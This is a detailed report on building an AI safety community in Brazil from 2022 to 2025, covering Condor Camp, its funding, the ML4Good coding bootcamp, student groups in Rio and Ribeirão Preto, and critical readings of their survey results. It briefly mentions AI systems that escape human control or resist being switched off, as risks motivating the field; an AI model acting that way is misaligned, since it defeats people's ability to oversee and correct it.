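# Building an AI safety community in Brazil, 2022–2025

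## Deciding whether and how to start in Brazil

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including catastrophic harm. Its technical side, alignment, is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Its political side, AI governance, covers the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use AI. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a new area gains researchers, organisations and jobs. Before 2022, most AI safety field-building focused on the United States and Europe. In 2022, a small network of organisers began trying it in Brazil, at first through Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian university students.

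Much of the early money and staff came from longtermists in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They worry especially about existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control. Very few people work on these problems, so longtermist funders pay to find more. Claire explained in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the grantmaker's team worked to increase the number of people willing and able to reduce the risks, rather than trying to reduce them directly.

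### Why Brazil

The main argument for starting in Brazil was that it had a great many good students, hardly any of whom had encountered the idea that advanced AI might be catastrophically dangerous. Rethink Priorities (2022), the research organisation that incubated Condor Camp, described the goal as finding "world-class talent in Brazil for longtermist causes" while also building up longtermism and EA in the country. Renan Araujo, the Brazilian lawyer who cofounded the camp, also thought that a first attempt in a new country would teach the field something whether or not it worked, and would introduce students and officials to the problem before it became urgent.

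Demand was the weak point. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey of the region by a Brazilian, found strong university groups in machine learning and language processing but no university lab with the staff and computing power for technical alignment research. National science councils, including Brazil's CNPq, had no identifiable budget line for AI safety. In *Aluna do Insper é escolhida para participar de curso em Oxford*, Toranzo reported that a law student on her way to the second camp in 2023 thought few Brazilians were interested in existential risk and there was little to work with.

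Some people in Brazil had already worked on safe AI. In *Curriculum vitae*, Kluge-Correa records founding the AI Robotics Ethics Society at a Catholic university in Rio Grande do Sul. The society later gave rise to a Network for Safe and Ethical AI, which started with a grant of about 3 million reais (roughly €500,000). But the AI debate in Latin America was mainly about bias, surveillance, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. The field was empty only in the narrower sense that Brazil lacked a community concerned with catastrophic risk.

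The shortage of jobs also largely determines, by default, what counts as success. A Brazilian student who becomes serious about AI safety will probably have to work for a foreign institution, remotely or by emigrating. Araujo's own career went that way. If the decisions that matter are made in a few rich countries and China, a talented person may do the most good by working for institutions there. A commenter on the 2026 survey made this argument about early-career people in Chile. But the programme is then recruiting for a field elsewhere, and Brazil gets a community only if some of those people stay, return or keep helping from abroad.

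### The first camp

Araujo joined Rethink Priorities in February 2022, on a team looking for large longtermist projects to launch. Condor Camp started as one of his research projects, Carmen Medina recalls in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*. Araujo cofounded and ran the camp, and Medina later took over as director. His manager, Linch Zhang, names no other founder in the team's account of 2022. Rethink Priorities later became the camp's fiscal sponsor, which meant handling its finances and administration.

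The pilot brought 13 Brazilian university students to Cusco, Peru, for six days, from 29 July to 3 August 2022. Nash (2022), in *Monthly Overload of EA*, had listed it as a ten-day programme, and Zhang still called it that afterwards. According to Rethink Priorities, the seminars covered pandemics, biosecurity, global health and poverty, and animal welfare as well as AI safety, so they went beyond existential risk. In November 2022 Araujo still described his work on the camp as a way into "scalable movement building" in low- and middle-income countries.

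Zhang thought the pilot had gone well in several respects and reported that alumni had founded student groups, though he had an interest in its success. The plans for 2023 still mixed AI safety hackathons with an introductory EA course in Portuguese, workshops for students from the international science olympiads, and another camp. The project was also looking for funding at a bad time.

### Growth, crisis and sudden attention

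In June 2023 Araujo published an account of the previous year for AI safety organisers in low- and middle-income countries, by which he meant developing countries with practically no AI safety community. He drew on Condor Camp and on conversations with dozens of organisers around the world. He divided the year into a growth phase, a crisis and a phase of mainstream attention. The account is one participant's interpretation. He called it a rough draft and gave no count of projects started or stopped.

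During the growth phase, until November 2022, money was fairly easy to get, especially for experiments, and most projects in poorer countries counted as experiments. Much of the optimism came from the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaker attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion (Fortune, 2022). It also invited a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, to spend budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars within about six months (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). Zhang was one of the fund's regrantors. He does not name the Cusco camp's funder in his account, so FTX may have contributed to the camp's origins only through the general optimism.

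The standard for starting a project was low in those months, and bright generalists from EA could lead one without deep knowledge of AI. Talk of AI catastrophe sounded odd and took a long chain of argument to justify, but Araujo thought little was at stake if it failed to persuade people, since most of these countries had no obvious role in advanced AI. His bigger difficulty was longtermism. People usually contrast it with present-day causes, which look much more pressing in a country with Brazil's poverty. He suggested pointing out that rare disasters also worsen ordinary problems, as COVID-19 did for schools, hospitals and economic growth. Many organisers were put off by the language of future generations, and he admitted that with Brazilians he had sometimes presented AI safety through more familiar EA causes.

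Then FTX collapsed. Some of the damage was immediate. The news organisation ProPublica, which had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried family foundation, told staff that the remaining payments were on hold. Other grantmakers became slower and more cautious for a time. Araujo believed, without data, that experimental projects suffered most, and his explanation of why this hit poorer countries harder is persuasive. Young organisers there more often help pay their families' bills, or feel they have few chances to get a career right, so they cannot wait months for a funder to regain confidence. Some had already moved on by the time the money came.

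The reputational loss may have been worse. EA was also dealing with scandals over racism and sexual harassment, and the public now associated AI safety with crypto. Araujo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that the work lacked rigour and resembled a doomsday cult. In response, he argued for caution in two memos, one for EA Brazil on the challenges of building longtermism there and another proposing that AI safety field-building slow down worldwide. He thought the bar for continuing had risen, though many organisers took a while to notice.

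Other evidence supports Araujo's view that funding fell, but not that the fall had a single cause. Zhang guessed that EA's total funds had halved twice during 2022, but he blamed the slump in technology shares as well as FTX and said he had not worked the figure out rigorously. Zhang's team, which included Araujo, spent roughly November 2022 to March 2023 reconsidering its strategy, according to a later account by Rethink Priorities. Those dates match Araujo's crisis phase almost to the month, but the match is weaker support than it looks because he was describing a period he had lived through on that team.

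The mood changed again in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject. Soon after the letter, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke out about the dangers, and existential risk reached Brazil's national news. Organisers no longer had to take people through a long argument, and Araujo found people more willing to change careers. Funding also became available again, though there was less than before and projects had to meet a higher standard to get it. The standard stayed high because the subject had become crowded. Officials had plenty of people to listen to, and after an amateurish first meeting they could turn to another group for good.

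### The turn towards AI, and who paid

By mid-2023, Araujo counted Condor Camp among the projects that had started out covering several causes and were shifting further towards AI safety. The second camp, held in Oxford that July, focused on AI. On his personal site, Araujo later described Condor Camp as preparing Brazilians to work on AI governance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where he now works, describes it on its page *Renan Araujo* as giving students a chance to shape AI research and policy.

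His phases suggest a local reason for the change. An organiser in Brazil could now discuss AI without first defending longtermism, and the subject was becoming less tied to EA just as EA's name had become a burden. Rethink Priorities, on which the project depended, was also narrowing its incubation work to extreme risks from advanced AI, which probably influenced the decision. Both pressures favoured the same change, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

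Open Philanthropy, the main known funder, did not adopt the new label. Its *Condor Camp* records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023 for a summer programme in which promising Brazilian students discuss existential risk. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $652,465 and described the purpose in nearly the same words. The two awards total $953,662. The 2026 survey of Latin America put the funder's spending on safety capacity across the region at roughly $800,000, which must be too low, since Condor Camp alone received more.

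Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears to have made no third grant to Condor Camp, which had wound down by 2026. The survey's author regarded dependence on one or two foreign funders as a constant danger for the region, and recalled that the collapse of FTX had led to EA outreach being cancelled across it. No public explanation attributes the camp's closure to a lack of funding, but the camp had received almost a million dollars from a single funder, which is the kind of dependence that concerned the author.

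### Start small, or start soon?

Araujo advised new organisers to begin with a modest teaching project, such as training a few colleagues or searching for talent, and probably not to advertise it widely. This would give them experience and a track record at little risk. They should ask experienced people for criticism early, before they have spent months on a plan. He thought organisers in many poorer countries might hesitate to ask because it feels riskier to them than it is. They should consider approaching decision-makers only once they have a track record and good feedback. He thought that going straight to policy research or lobbying, as some people wanted to do, was usually a mistake. impactRIO, a student group that started in Rio de Janeiro in July 2023 with support from Condor among others, is the kind of beginning he had in mind.

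This order works best against the risk of discrediting the subject. A reading group that goes badly embarrasses a few students, while a bad meeting with a minister may make officials unwilling to listen to anyone in the field. Even so, the cult warnings reached participants in Condor Camp, a small teaching project. The warnings came from EA's reputation elsewhere, which starting small in Brazil could do little to change. Feedback from experienced AI safety people is not a complete remedy either, since most of them are abroad and already convinced that the subject matters. They can spot a weak curriculum, but they may be poor judges of how the project looks to a Brazilian professor.

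On feeding AI capabilities, meaning work that makes systems more powerful rather than safer, I think the advice offers very little protection.

Araujo worried that teaching people about AI safety could speed up AI development. He had recently met people from poorer countries who accepted the safety arguments, went abroad on fellowships and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. At one EA conference, at least three people told him they wanted to build AI apps. Political outreach carries a similar risk. Governments in developing countries tend to see AI as something to catch up on, and an organiser who promotes safety in those terms may end up promoting the race to build AI. Brazilian presidents of left and right have similarly treated strict environmental protection as a luxury of rich countries. When a reader replied that it was too late to worry about speeding up AI, Araujo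 agreed that the concern was smaller than before but did not agree that it had gone away.

The remaining danger is low counterfactual impact, meaning that participants would have done much the same without the programme. Araujo pointed out that the most talented people would find international opportunities anyway. Condor's organisers listed this as a possible failure in a later funding request, *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, and planned to address it by advertising to and selecting students who were new to the field. That helps only partly, because they also promised outreach to top universities, whose students are the most likely to find opportunities on their own. A fairer test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Of the 35 students who took the online course before the Oxford camp, 17 went on to Oxford, which left 18 for a rough comparison.

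Araujo gave reasons why his caution might be mistaken. Public interest in AI could fade, and organisers who waited would have missed the months when people were most willing to listen. Whoever arrives first may also set the tone of a national debate. He acknowledged that he might instead be too willing to proceed, because field-building could do net harm by advancing capabilities, in which case it should pause. He also warned that countries differ so much that his generalisations might fit none of them.

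Waiting to work on policy could have meant missing the chance to influence Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338. The bill entered the Senate in May 2023, a month before Araujo published his advice, and went through years of drafting and a dozen public hearings. By the time of the 2026 survey, it covered general-purpose models and the reporting of serious incidents, but had no provision on loss of control and no threshold based on computing power. An inexperienced group might well have achieved nothing in the hearings, or made a lasting bad impression. But an organiser who followed Araujo's order from the start would have spent much of the drafting period teaching students and building a track record.

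## Running residential camps and a technical bootcamp

Condor did most of its teaching at residential camps that lasted about a week. After the pilot in Cusco, it held two more camps for Brazilian students, helped run a coding bootcamp in Brazil, and then ran the camp in South Africa.

| Date | Place | Programme | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Oxford | Second Condor Camp | 17 |
| 10–15 February 2024 | Mexico City | Third Condor Camp | 17 |
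| 18–28 July 2024 | Brazil | ML4Good Brasil, a coding bootcamp | No public figure |
| November 2024 | South Africa | Condor Camp South Africa | 24 |
| 17–19 December 2024 | Singapore | Condor Camp for Southeast Asia (planned) | No public figure |

Condor gave two different counts of its earlier camps. In its funding request for South Africa, Condor Camp counted three camps for Brazilian students, but *Condor Global Southeast Asia*, its sign-up form for Singapore, lists four past locations: Oxford, Mexico City, São Paulo and Aranwa Valley. Aranwa Valley is almost certainly the 2022 pilot, because Aranwa is the name of a hotel in the Sacred Valley near Cusco. FGV, a Brazilian university and research foundation that sent students to Mexico City, described that camp as the third edition, and Condor still counted only three some months later. Condor also mentioned the ML4Good bootcamp and "other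 short programs", and São Paulo was probably the site of one of those rather than a fourth camp.

### From application to project grant

Condor looked for students who were curious about AI safety but could not see a way to work on it. For Mexico City, it filled seven of the 17 places for Brazilians with students from FGV, and all seven studied at the School of Applied Mathematics on scholarships from the same FGV centre. The Rio student group impactRIO had 11 applicants, five of them successful, and counted six more successful applicants among people it had reached through wider publicity. That makes 11 successful applicants, more than the seven from FGV, so some of them presumably studied elsewhere.

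Recruiting through one city had advantages. At least two programmes pay for students, many of them science olympiad medallists, to live in Rio, so those programmes had already done much of the searching. Students who know each other can also keep a project going after the camp more easily than strangers scattered across the country. But Condor had promised to choose people new to the field, and members of a group that was already running a ten-session alignment course did not fit that description well.

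The Mexico City camp combined lectures on alignment and governance, which Condor called masterclasses, with workshops, career panels and office hours. Condor's programme also included short talks by participants and practical exercises with the speakers as mentors. Specialists from several countries taught, and two students from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. The participants also went on to the Latin American EA conference, which may explain why a camp for Brazilians took place in Mexico.

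FGV's headline described all this as an event on "humanitarian problems". Condor had narrowed its subject to AI by then, but the university was writing for the general public and evidently still found the broader description easier to use. Condor worried that students would find the ideas too weird. Its remedy was to present them scientifically, involve respected organisations and encourage participants to attack the arguments. This was sensible, given that professors had warned some earlier participants about a doomsday cult, but it depends on having speakers who welcome criticism.

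Condor also worried that a camp would produce only interest, so participants drafted projects to finish at home, and Condor offered small grants to help them do it. The South African budget included $8,000 for these grants, or about $360 for each of the 22 students Condor then expected. That might pay for some computing time or a few free weekends, but it would not support anyone through a career change. Condor had the more modest aim that alumni would be applying for suitable openings within six to 12 months, with some company and encouragement.

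José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, first heard about AI safety at a Condor Camp. According to *Contributors*, the staff page of Dovetail, a small research group that studies the mathematics of agents, he then received a grant to work through a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. He also created and taught CondorXL, a deep learning course for other Condor alumni.

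The existence of CondorXL suggests a gap in what the camps teach. A week of lectures and career advice may persuade a good mathematician to try alignment research, but it is too short to teach the machine learning that most of this research requires.

### Ten days of coding

The July 2024 bootcamp was meant to fill that gap. ML4Good had started in France in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, and had since run bootcamps in Switzerland, Germany and the UK. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp had produced the most full-time commitments to the field for the money spent. Oliveira gave no figures for the comparison and had not been with ML4Good at the very beginning.

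ML4Good Brasil lasted ten days and took people from Brazil and neighbouring countries who already had some coding experience. Participants coded from scratch GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They also implemented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly, and tried out interpretability techniques for working out what is happening inside a model. Talks and discussions covered testing models for dangerous abilities, the ways AI might cause a disaster, and company and international rules. Participants spent an afternoon reading research on a topic they had chosen and two and a half days on a project. Career planning and individual mentoring came at the end.

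So the bootcamp contained a small career camp, but spent its other days on technical work. Condor Camp students can do well without writing any code and leave with a plan and a project proposal, whereas ML4Good students build something that the teacher can run. That makes their learning much easier to check, although it is little evidence of whether they will ever work on safety. The same skills are useful for building ordinary AI products, which is why Araujo worried about talent drifting into capabilities work.

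ML4Good tried to address this through selection. Oliveira said that a candidate's motivation and plans counted for more than technical background. By the time Oliveira was interviewed, a typical bootcamp drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 people for roughly 15 minutes each and accepted about 20. They had added the interviews because written applications had become hard to judge, particularly since applicants could use language models to fake motivation. Fifteen minutes is little time to detect this, but an interview is probably better than another essay question.

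Three of the eight impactRIO members who applied to ML4Good got places, as did two other people the group had reached. Everyone accepted agreed to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys afterwards. ML4Good offered little follow-up apart from occasional meetups and news, so Condor, which had an alumni network and wanted to stay in touch with people, was in principle a good partner.

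Nobody seems to have published a participant count or any results for the Brazilian bootcamp. Brazil had career camps and a coding bootcamp within six months of each other, and some of the same people recruited for both. Asking participants in both programs the same follow-up questions could have tested whether the extra technical training made students more likely to enter the field. The founder's finding in France does not settle this for Brazil, which had far fewer jobs and supervisors for newly trained students.

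### What happened to the alumni

The camps have at least some follow-up data. Condor surveyed the second cohort 12 months after its camp and the third cohort six months after its own, so both surveys took place in about July or August 2024. The response rate was 70%, or about 24 people if Condor contacted all 34 from Oxford and Mexico City.

Condor reported that 4% of alumni were in AI safety positions, 23% had engaged in AI safety research, 25% were working on community building and 32% had shifted towards AI safety careers. These categories can overlap, so the percentages should not be added together. Condor also reported that 47% had found the camp very helpful for their careers. It uses the word "position" broadly. One of its two examples is a research assistant at GovAI, a British AI governance research organisation, and the other is a fellow at SPAR, a part-time programme that gives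 newcomers a research project and a mentor.

It is unclear whom the percentages describe. No whole number of people out of 24 comes to 23% or 32%. The 47 students from the three Brazilian camps fit better, since two would be 4%, 11 would be 23% and 15 would be 32%. Condor may have combined survey answers with what it knew about other alumni, but it did not publish the counts.

If the percentages instead describe only those who replied, and nobody who ignored the survey changed course, then the 32% who shifted are about 22% of all alumni, since 70% answered. The 4% in positions falls to about 3%, which is one person in a group of 34. Research falls to 16% and community building to about 18%. The second assumption is pessimistic, since some people doing excellent work never answer surveys. But alumni who have lost interest have the least reason to reply, so the true share who shifted is probably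 between 22% and 32%.

That would still be a respectable result for undergraduates six or 12 months after a short camp. Few of them could have taken a full-time job by then, so the 4% is a poor measure of the camp. ML4Good has since begun recruiting more working professionals, partly because they are easier to place and partly because its board expects advanced AI soon. By comparison, Condor's work with undergraduates would take longer to produce results, and a survey in 2024 was too early to show most of them.

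The larger difficulty is knowing how many of these students would have entered AI safety anyway. Condor asked only the latest cohort about this, and 82% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without the camp. With 17 participants, that is at most 14 people. They had also just received a free trip abroad from Condor, and students who have seen only one route into a field can't judge the others well. Some other routes were open, since all five impactRIO members who applied to workshops run by the Global Challenges Project, which introduces students to AI and pandemic risks, got in.

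Condor called its effect on participants' career plans "uniquely significant", but 14 answers are far too few to support that claim. It did not report what happened to the 18 students who took the online course before the Oxford camp but did not attend the camp.

Overall, 76% of respondents agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety, compared with 90% of the latest cohort, which attended the Mexico City camp. If the two cohorts replied at similar rates, only about 60% of the Oxford group agreed. The Mexico City camp may have been better, but it is just as possible that gratitude fades between the sixth month and the twelfth. In that case, Condor should have surveyed the Mexico City group again in early 2025 before concluding that the camp had improved.

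The most convincing outcome involves only two students. They wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, and started a class on the subject at FGV in Rio. Without a comparison group, one can't be sure that the camp caused this. But the class is evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers, and it can reach students who didn't attend a camp.

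### South Africa and the cost of a place

Condor published a detailed list of expenses only for its South African camp, so it is the best guide to what the format costs. Condor chose South Africa because it thought AI safety organisers had neglected African students, and because a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, could support them afterwards. It planned seven full days of teaching for 22 students, with six speakers, four organisers and three volunteers.

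Condor committed $50,000 of its own and asked for another $25,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund such projects. The Manifund profile of Medina, Condor's director, lists $656 in matched donations for the camp, so nearly all the money must have come from Condor's existing funds or from donors elsewhere.

Twenty-four people took part, and Condor put total spending at $61,004, or about $2,540 each. The venue and catering cost $37,853, travel $10,955, and local contractors and speakers $10,900. All the items Condor listed add up to $66,436, or about $2,770 each, and Condor did not explain the difference. It listed nothing for the pay of its permanent staff or for the post-camp grants in the original budget. Open Philanthropy's two awards to Condor came to more than 15 times the stated cost of this camp, so much of the organisation's running costs probably fall outside any camp's accounts.

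ML4Good bootcamps were cheaper. Oliveira said they cost €30,000 on average for about 20 people, or roughly €1,500 each. One cost €22,000 for 20 participants over eight days, and another cost about €40,000 for 26. Brazil and Colombia were much cheaper than the UK, where renting a venue is expensive, so the Brazilian bootcamp may well have cost less than average. The largest expense was staff, which included a teacher, two to four assistants and sometimes a cook.

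Part of the gap arises because ML4Good asked participants to pay for their own travel, with some support for those who could not, and Oliveira mentioned a limit of €180 per person. Without travel, the South African total falls to about $2,090 per person, which is still well above €1,500 for a programme that did not last longer. The comparison is probably worse for Brazilians, because Condor held all three of their camps abroad. Oxford and Mexico City may have attracted better applicants and speakers than a hotel outside São Paulo would have, but nobody has shown that the difference justified the cost of the flights.

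The South African camp had mixed results. Eight of the 24 participants applied for entry-level positions, including a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two went further. Six participants set up the first AI safety groups at their universities, four at Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. Another two worked through the Cape Town group on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These are good early signs, and the two student groups could outlast the camp.

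Condor also asked participants before and after the camp what was keeping them out of the field. The number who worried that they did not know enough fell from 15 to eight, while worry about contacts fell from 11 to nine and uncertainty about career paths from 11 to eight. The number worried about funding doubled from five to ten, or from 20% to 40% by Condor's calculation.

Those percentages assume 25 answers each time, one more than the number of participants. Some other ratings work out to only 18 respondents. For example, the 83.33% who would recommend the camp to friends is 15 of 18. If only 18 people answered the second set of questions about barriers, most of the improvement disappears. Worry about knowledge would have fallen from 60% to 44%, uncertainty about careers would not have changed, and worry about contacts would have risen slightly. Worry about funding would have risen from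 20% to 56%.

Students who spend a week with people from the field learn how few paid positions it has and how much depends on a handful of foreign donors. They may have left more worried about funding because they had a more accurate picture of the field. The increase in worry is therefore not a sign that the teaching failed, but it does mean that Condor was persuading students to want a career faster than anybody was creating jobs for them. Small project grants were never going to fix that. The same would apply in Brazil, although Condor published no equivalent figures for its Brazilian camps.

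### After South Africa

Condor planned its next camp for Singapore in December 2024. It invited Southeast Asians aged 18 to 25 to register interest in the three-day camp, with all costs covered. No public account confirms that it took place, and the South African camp appears to be the last for which Condor reported results.

One organiser left before the South African camp, so Condor handed more of the operations to its local partners. Leo Arruda, who had also worked at Condor, became co-director of EA Brazil. ML4Good advertised another bootcamp for Latin Americans with some coding experience, to be held in Colombia in April 2025.

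There is no public record of a Condor camp in 2025, and by 2026 the camp had wound down. Medina's Manifund profile still gives the title of director at the Condor Initiative but lists no project after South Africa, so it is unclear whether the organisation survives in some form. If it has closed permanently, there may be nobody left to ask the Oxford and Mexico City students what they are doing now, when the first of them are reaching an age at which their answers would be informative.

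## Running university groups and a hackathon

A student group costs much less than a camp and can meet all year, but it depends on volunteers who also have to study for their degrees. Brazil's first two AI safety groups both started around July 2023. impactRIO, in Rio de Janeiro, appears to have survived into 2026. ALAI-USP, a University of São Paulo (USP) group in the inland city of Ribeirão Preto, ran a hackathon in December 2023 and seems to have stopped within months.

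### Why the Rio group chose AI safety

João Lucas Duim, an applied mathematics student and Condor Camp alumnus, led impactRIO. Condor, EA Brazil and the University Group Accelerator Program, which coaches new EA student groups, helped start it. In early 2024 the group also had support from the forerunner of the Fieldbuilder Support Program run by Kairos, a nonprofit that works with AI safety student groups. The programme paired each new organiser with an experienced one for at least three weeks to plan the semester.

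None of these backers could supply local experts. The organisers knew of only about five Brazilians who worked on AI safety full time, and before they started, no other students at their university had heard of the subject.

They chose AI safety over general effective altruism (EA) anyway, because they expected more students to join and hoped to interest professors as well. Rio's universities had strong programmes in AI and related fields, so a group about AI had an obvious audience. *AI safety university groups* makes a similar case from a semester's experience at several universities, reporting that reading groups drew dozens of people, many of whom general EA outreach would have missed.

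impactRIO ran EA meetups on the side, and these give the choice some local support. The organisers planned short talks every month but sometimes had to cancel, either because of extreme weather or because they couldn't find enough people to speak or attend. The comparison is a little unfair, since they put as little effort into the meetups as they could.

### Three courses

The group taught through reading fellowships, which are weekly discussion courses. The first ran in the second half of 2023 and covered alignment because the organisers knew more about the technical side of AI safety than about governance. They used reading lists from BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that runs AI safety courses.

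The course had ten sessions, each meant to last an hour. The term was short and full of holidays, so the organisers usually ran two back to back, and participants had to cover two different subjects in two hours. The organisers agreed this was bad but had no other room in the calendar.

In the first half of 2024 they ran two courses, one on governance and one on advanced alignment, again with ten sessions each. Sessions now lasted 90 minutes and covered one subject. A half-hour snack break between the two courses' sessions let everyone meet, which mattered because only four people took both.

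The organisers concluded that 90-minute sessions were best because they balanced depth with breadth. Participants gave the first course 9.5 out of 10 for productivity and the two later courses, which had longer sessions, an average of 9.3. These ratings don't show which length was better, because the participants and the material had also changed. The organisers were relying on their own experience, which is probably good enough for setting a timetable.

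Reading was a bigger problem. Many participants came without having read the texts, and in the surveys they complained that the readings were too many and too long. They also found the pace fast and wanted more time to think alone. Some lacked the technical background for the governance discussions, and some disliked having to share essays they had written in a hurry. Others struggled because much of the material was in English.

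The organisers proposed more reminders and summaries, and tried giving people tasks to do during the session. Assigning less reading would have answered the complaint more directly. But the facilitators had been trained to moderate a discussion, not to explain technical material, and a group has little to discuss when nobody has done the reading and the facilitator can't teach it. Two guest speakers who did safety-related research full time helped, and the organisers wanted more speakers like them.

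### What the participants reported

Twenty-six people completed at least one course. Nine said they had changed their career plans to contribute to AI safety, and two said the group had accelerated plans they already had. If all nine were among the 26, they make up 35%, close to the 32% of alumni whom Condor reported as having shifted towards AI safety careers. Five members went on to Condor Camp, so some people may be included in both figures. Both organisations could reasonably claim to have influenced them, but adding the results together would count them twice.

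Most participants were in their second year, and only about seven were in their final year or had graduated. Second-year students can easily change their career plans and just as easily change them back.

The group also asked participants to compare the course with what they would otherwise have done with their time.

| Value compared with the alternative | Governance | Advanced alignment |
|---|---|---|
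| More than 10 times as good | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 10 times | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 times | 3 | 1 |
| The same | 0 | 1 |
| 50% to 100% as good | 1 | 0 |
| Total answers | 10 | 9 |

17 of the 19 answers favoured the course. Because of the overlap between the courses, those answers may have come from as few as 15 people. Overall satisfaction averaged 9.7 for governance and 9.3 for advanced alignment.

These very good scores show that the people who answered liked the courses, but they are much weaker evidence of what the courses changed. Anyone who dropped out from boredom is probably missing from the scores, and the group did not publish how many people started. Students who sign up for ten sessions on AI safety are already more interested in it than their classmates, and some would have found the field without help. The answer "more than ten times" is also hard to interpret, because students were comparing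 the course with how they imagined they would otherwise have spent the evening, and it most likely means that they were enthusiastic.

The organisers had better evidence than this. They asked some of the same questions before and after each course and found it very useful to compare the answers, but they published none of those figures and reported no comparison group.

Organisers and members made at least 27 visits to international EA and AI safety events, a count that may include the same person more than once. One person went to a machine learning bootcamp in Cambridge and one to a retreat for university organisers. Duim lists both, so those two visits were presumably the leader's own. Five people applied for AI safety research fellowships, but no results have been published. The organisers estimated that eight people were highly engaged, which is probably the best guide to the size of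 the group.

### Losing the university's support

Around the middle of 2024, the university told impactRIO that it disagreed with the group's existence and stopped supporting it. The group had never been an official club. Its organisers did not name the university, but Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory kept by volunteers, lists impactRIO at FGV.

Some parts of FGV evidently liked what the students were doing. A few months earlier, the university had publicised its students' trip to the Condor Camp in Mexico City and mentioned that Duim was a mentor there. It had also hosted an EA Brazil event on careers, after which staff from its careers centre were keen to work with the organisers.

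The organisers blamed poor communication. They thought they had done everything required of them, but had wrongly assumed that the university would tell everyone who needed to know. They wrote that in future they would keep all the relevant staff informed whenever they needed permission. Only the organisers' account is public, and the university may have objected to the paperwork, the subject or the connection with EA, which would call for quite different responses.

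In the first version of their account, the organisers said the group needed either authorisation or independence to survive. In a later version, they left out that warning and called the loss of support temporary, so the two sides probably reached some arrangement.

The group seems to have recovered. In spring 2026 Alignment Ecosystem Development still listed it as active at FGV, running courses based on BlueDot's. Duim, by then a master's student, was still its director. On Kairos' page for the Pathfinder Fellowship, the mentoring programme's successor, an FGV student identified only as João credits the programme with the existence of his group. He is probably Duim or another impactRIO organiser. The page invites applications, so Kairos chose a flattering quotation. impactRIO has published no participant numbers or survey results since 2024, so it is unclear whether the group is larger or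 smaller than before the dispute.

### A hackathon in Ribeirão Preto

The Rio organisers wanted to hold a hackathon, a short competition in which teams work on a problem, but kept putting it off because they feared doing it badly. ALAI-USP held one about five months after it started. In *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology*, the organisers explain that cash prizes attract students, that people who start a short event tend to finish it, and that hackathons cost little. They also hoped to recruit members and spread the ideas of effective altruism.

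The organisers held the hackathon at SUPERA Parque, a business incubator linked to USP. Daniel Takaki, the head of a company that had run more than 100 hackathons, volunteered to help. Teams could work on training language models with human feedback or on stopping them from making things up. Fifty-two people registered, 30 took part and the organisers received three submissions.

That is a low number for 30 people. Unless the teams were very large, most participants submitted nothing, which weakens the argument that short events keep people to the end. The organisers also claimed an impact on more than 50 people, a figure that almost certainly includes some who registered but never came. Twelve people expressed interest in joining the EA community. The organisers gave no equivalent number for AI safety and did not report costs.

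Students at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had run a similar event in February 2023, with 40 people attending in person and ten online. Teams of up to four worked together for two days and then had two more days to finish remotely, with help from mentors abroad. The organisers received 13 submissions. They called the event a "Thinkathon" to avoid putting off people who couldn't code, and offered six problems, some of them for students of policy or psychology.

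The extra days and the easier problems probably explain much of the difference, though the Chileans also struggled with hard problems. About three-quarters of their teams first chose one of two open research problems: how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal in training, and how to build one that will let people switch it off. Most got stuck quickly. Even so, nine of the 13 submissions were about these problems, and the organisers thought most of the proposals were good, if modest.

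The Chilean problems were also closer to AI safety than those at ALAI-USP's hackathon, which were about getting chatbots to follow human feedback and make fewer things up. Any company selling a chatbot wants that too, so a student could enjoy ALAI-USP's hackathon and leave more interested in ordinary AI products.

Of the 26 people who answered the Chilean survey, 76% had not heard of AI safety before. They reported a noticeable rise in their interest in working on it, but the organisers asked about earlier interest only after the event, when people may have remembered it as lower than it was. Food and prizes cost about $35 a person. A place at Condor's South African camp cost roughly 70 times as much, so a hackathon can be worthwhile even if it changes very few careers.

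Beginners can finish a project when the event is well organized. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* describes a 2026 event in Colombia where 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of them with no previous AI safety research. The event was part of an international competition by Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons. The competition also had a site in Brazil, which Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* advertised as three days of living and working together in Florianópolis.

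### Why groups stop

By mid-2024, the Rio organisers believed that ALAI-USP was inactive. ALAI-USP has not explained what happened. At the time of the hackathon, it claimed 30 active members, 20 graduates of its own reading course and more than 130 attendees at its career talks, so a lack of interest is not an obvious explanation.

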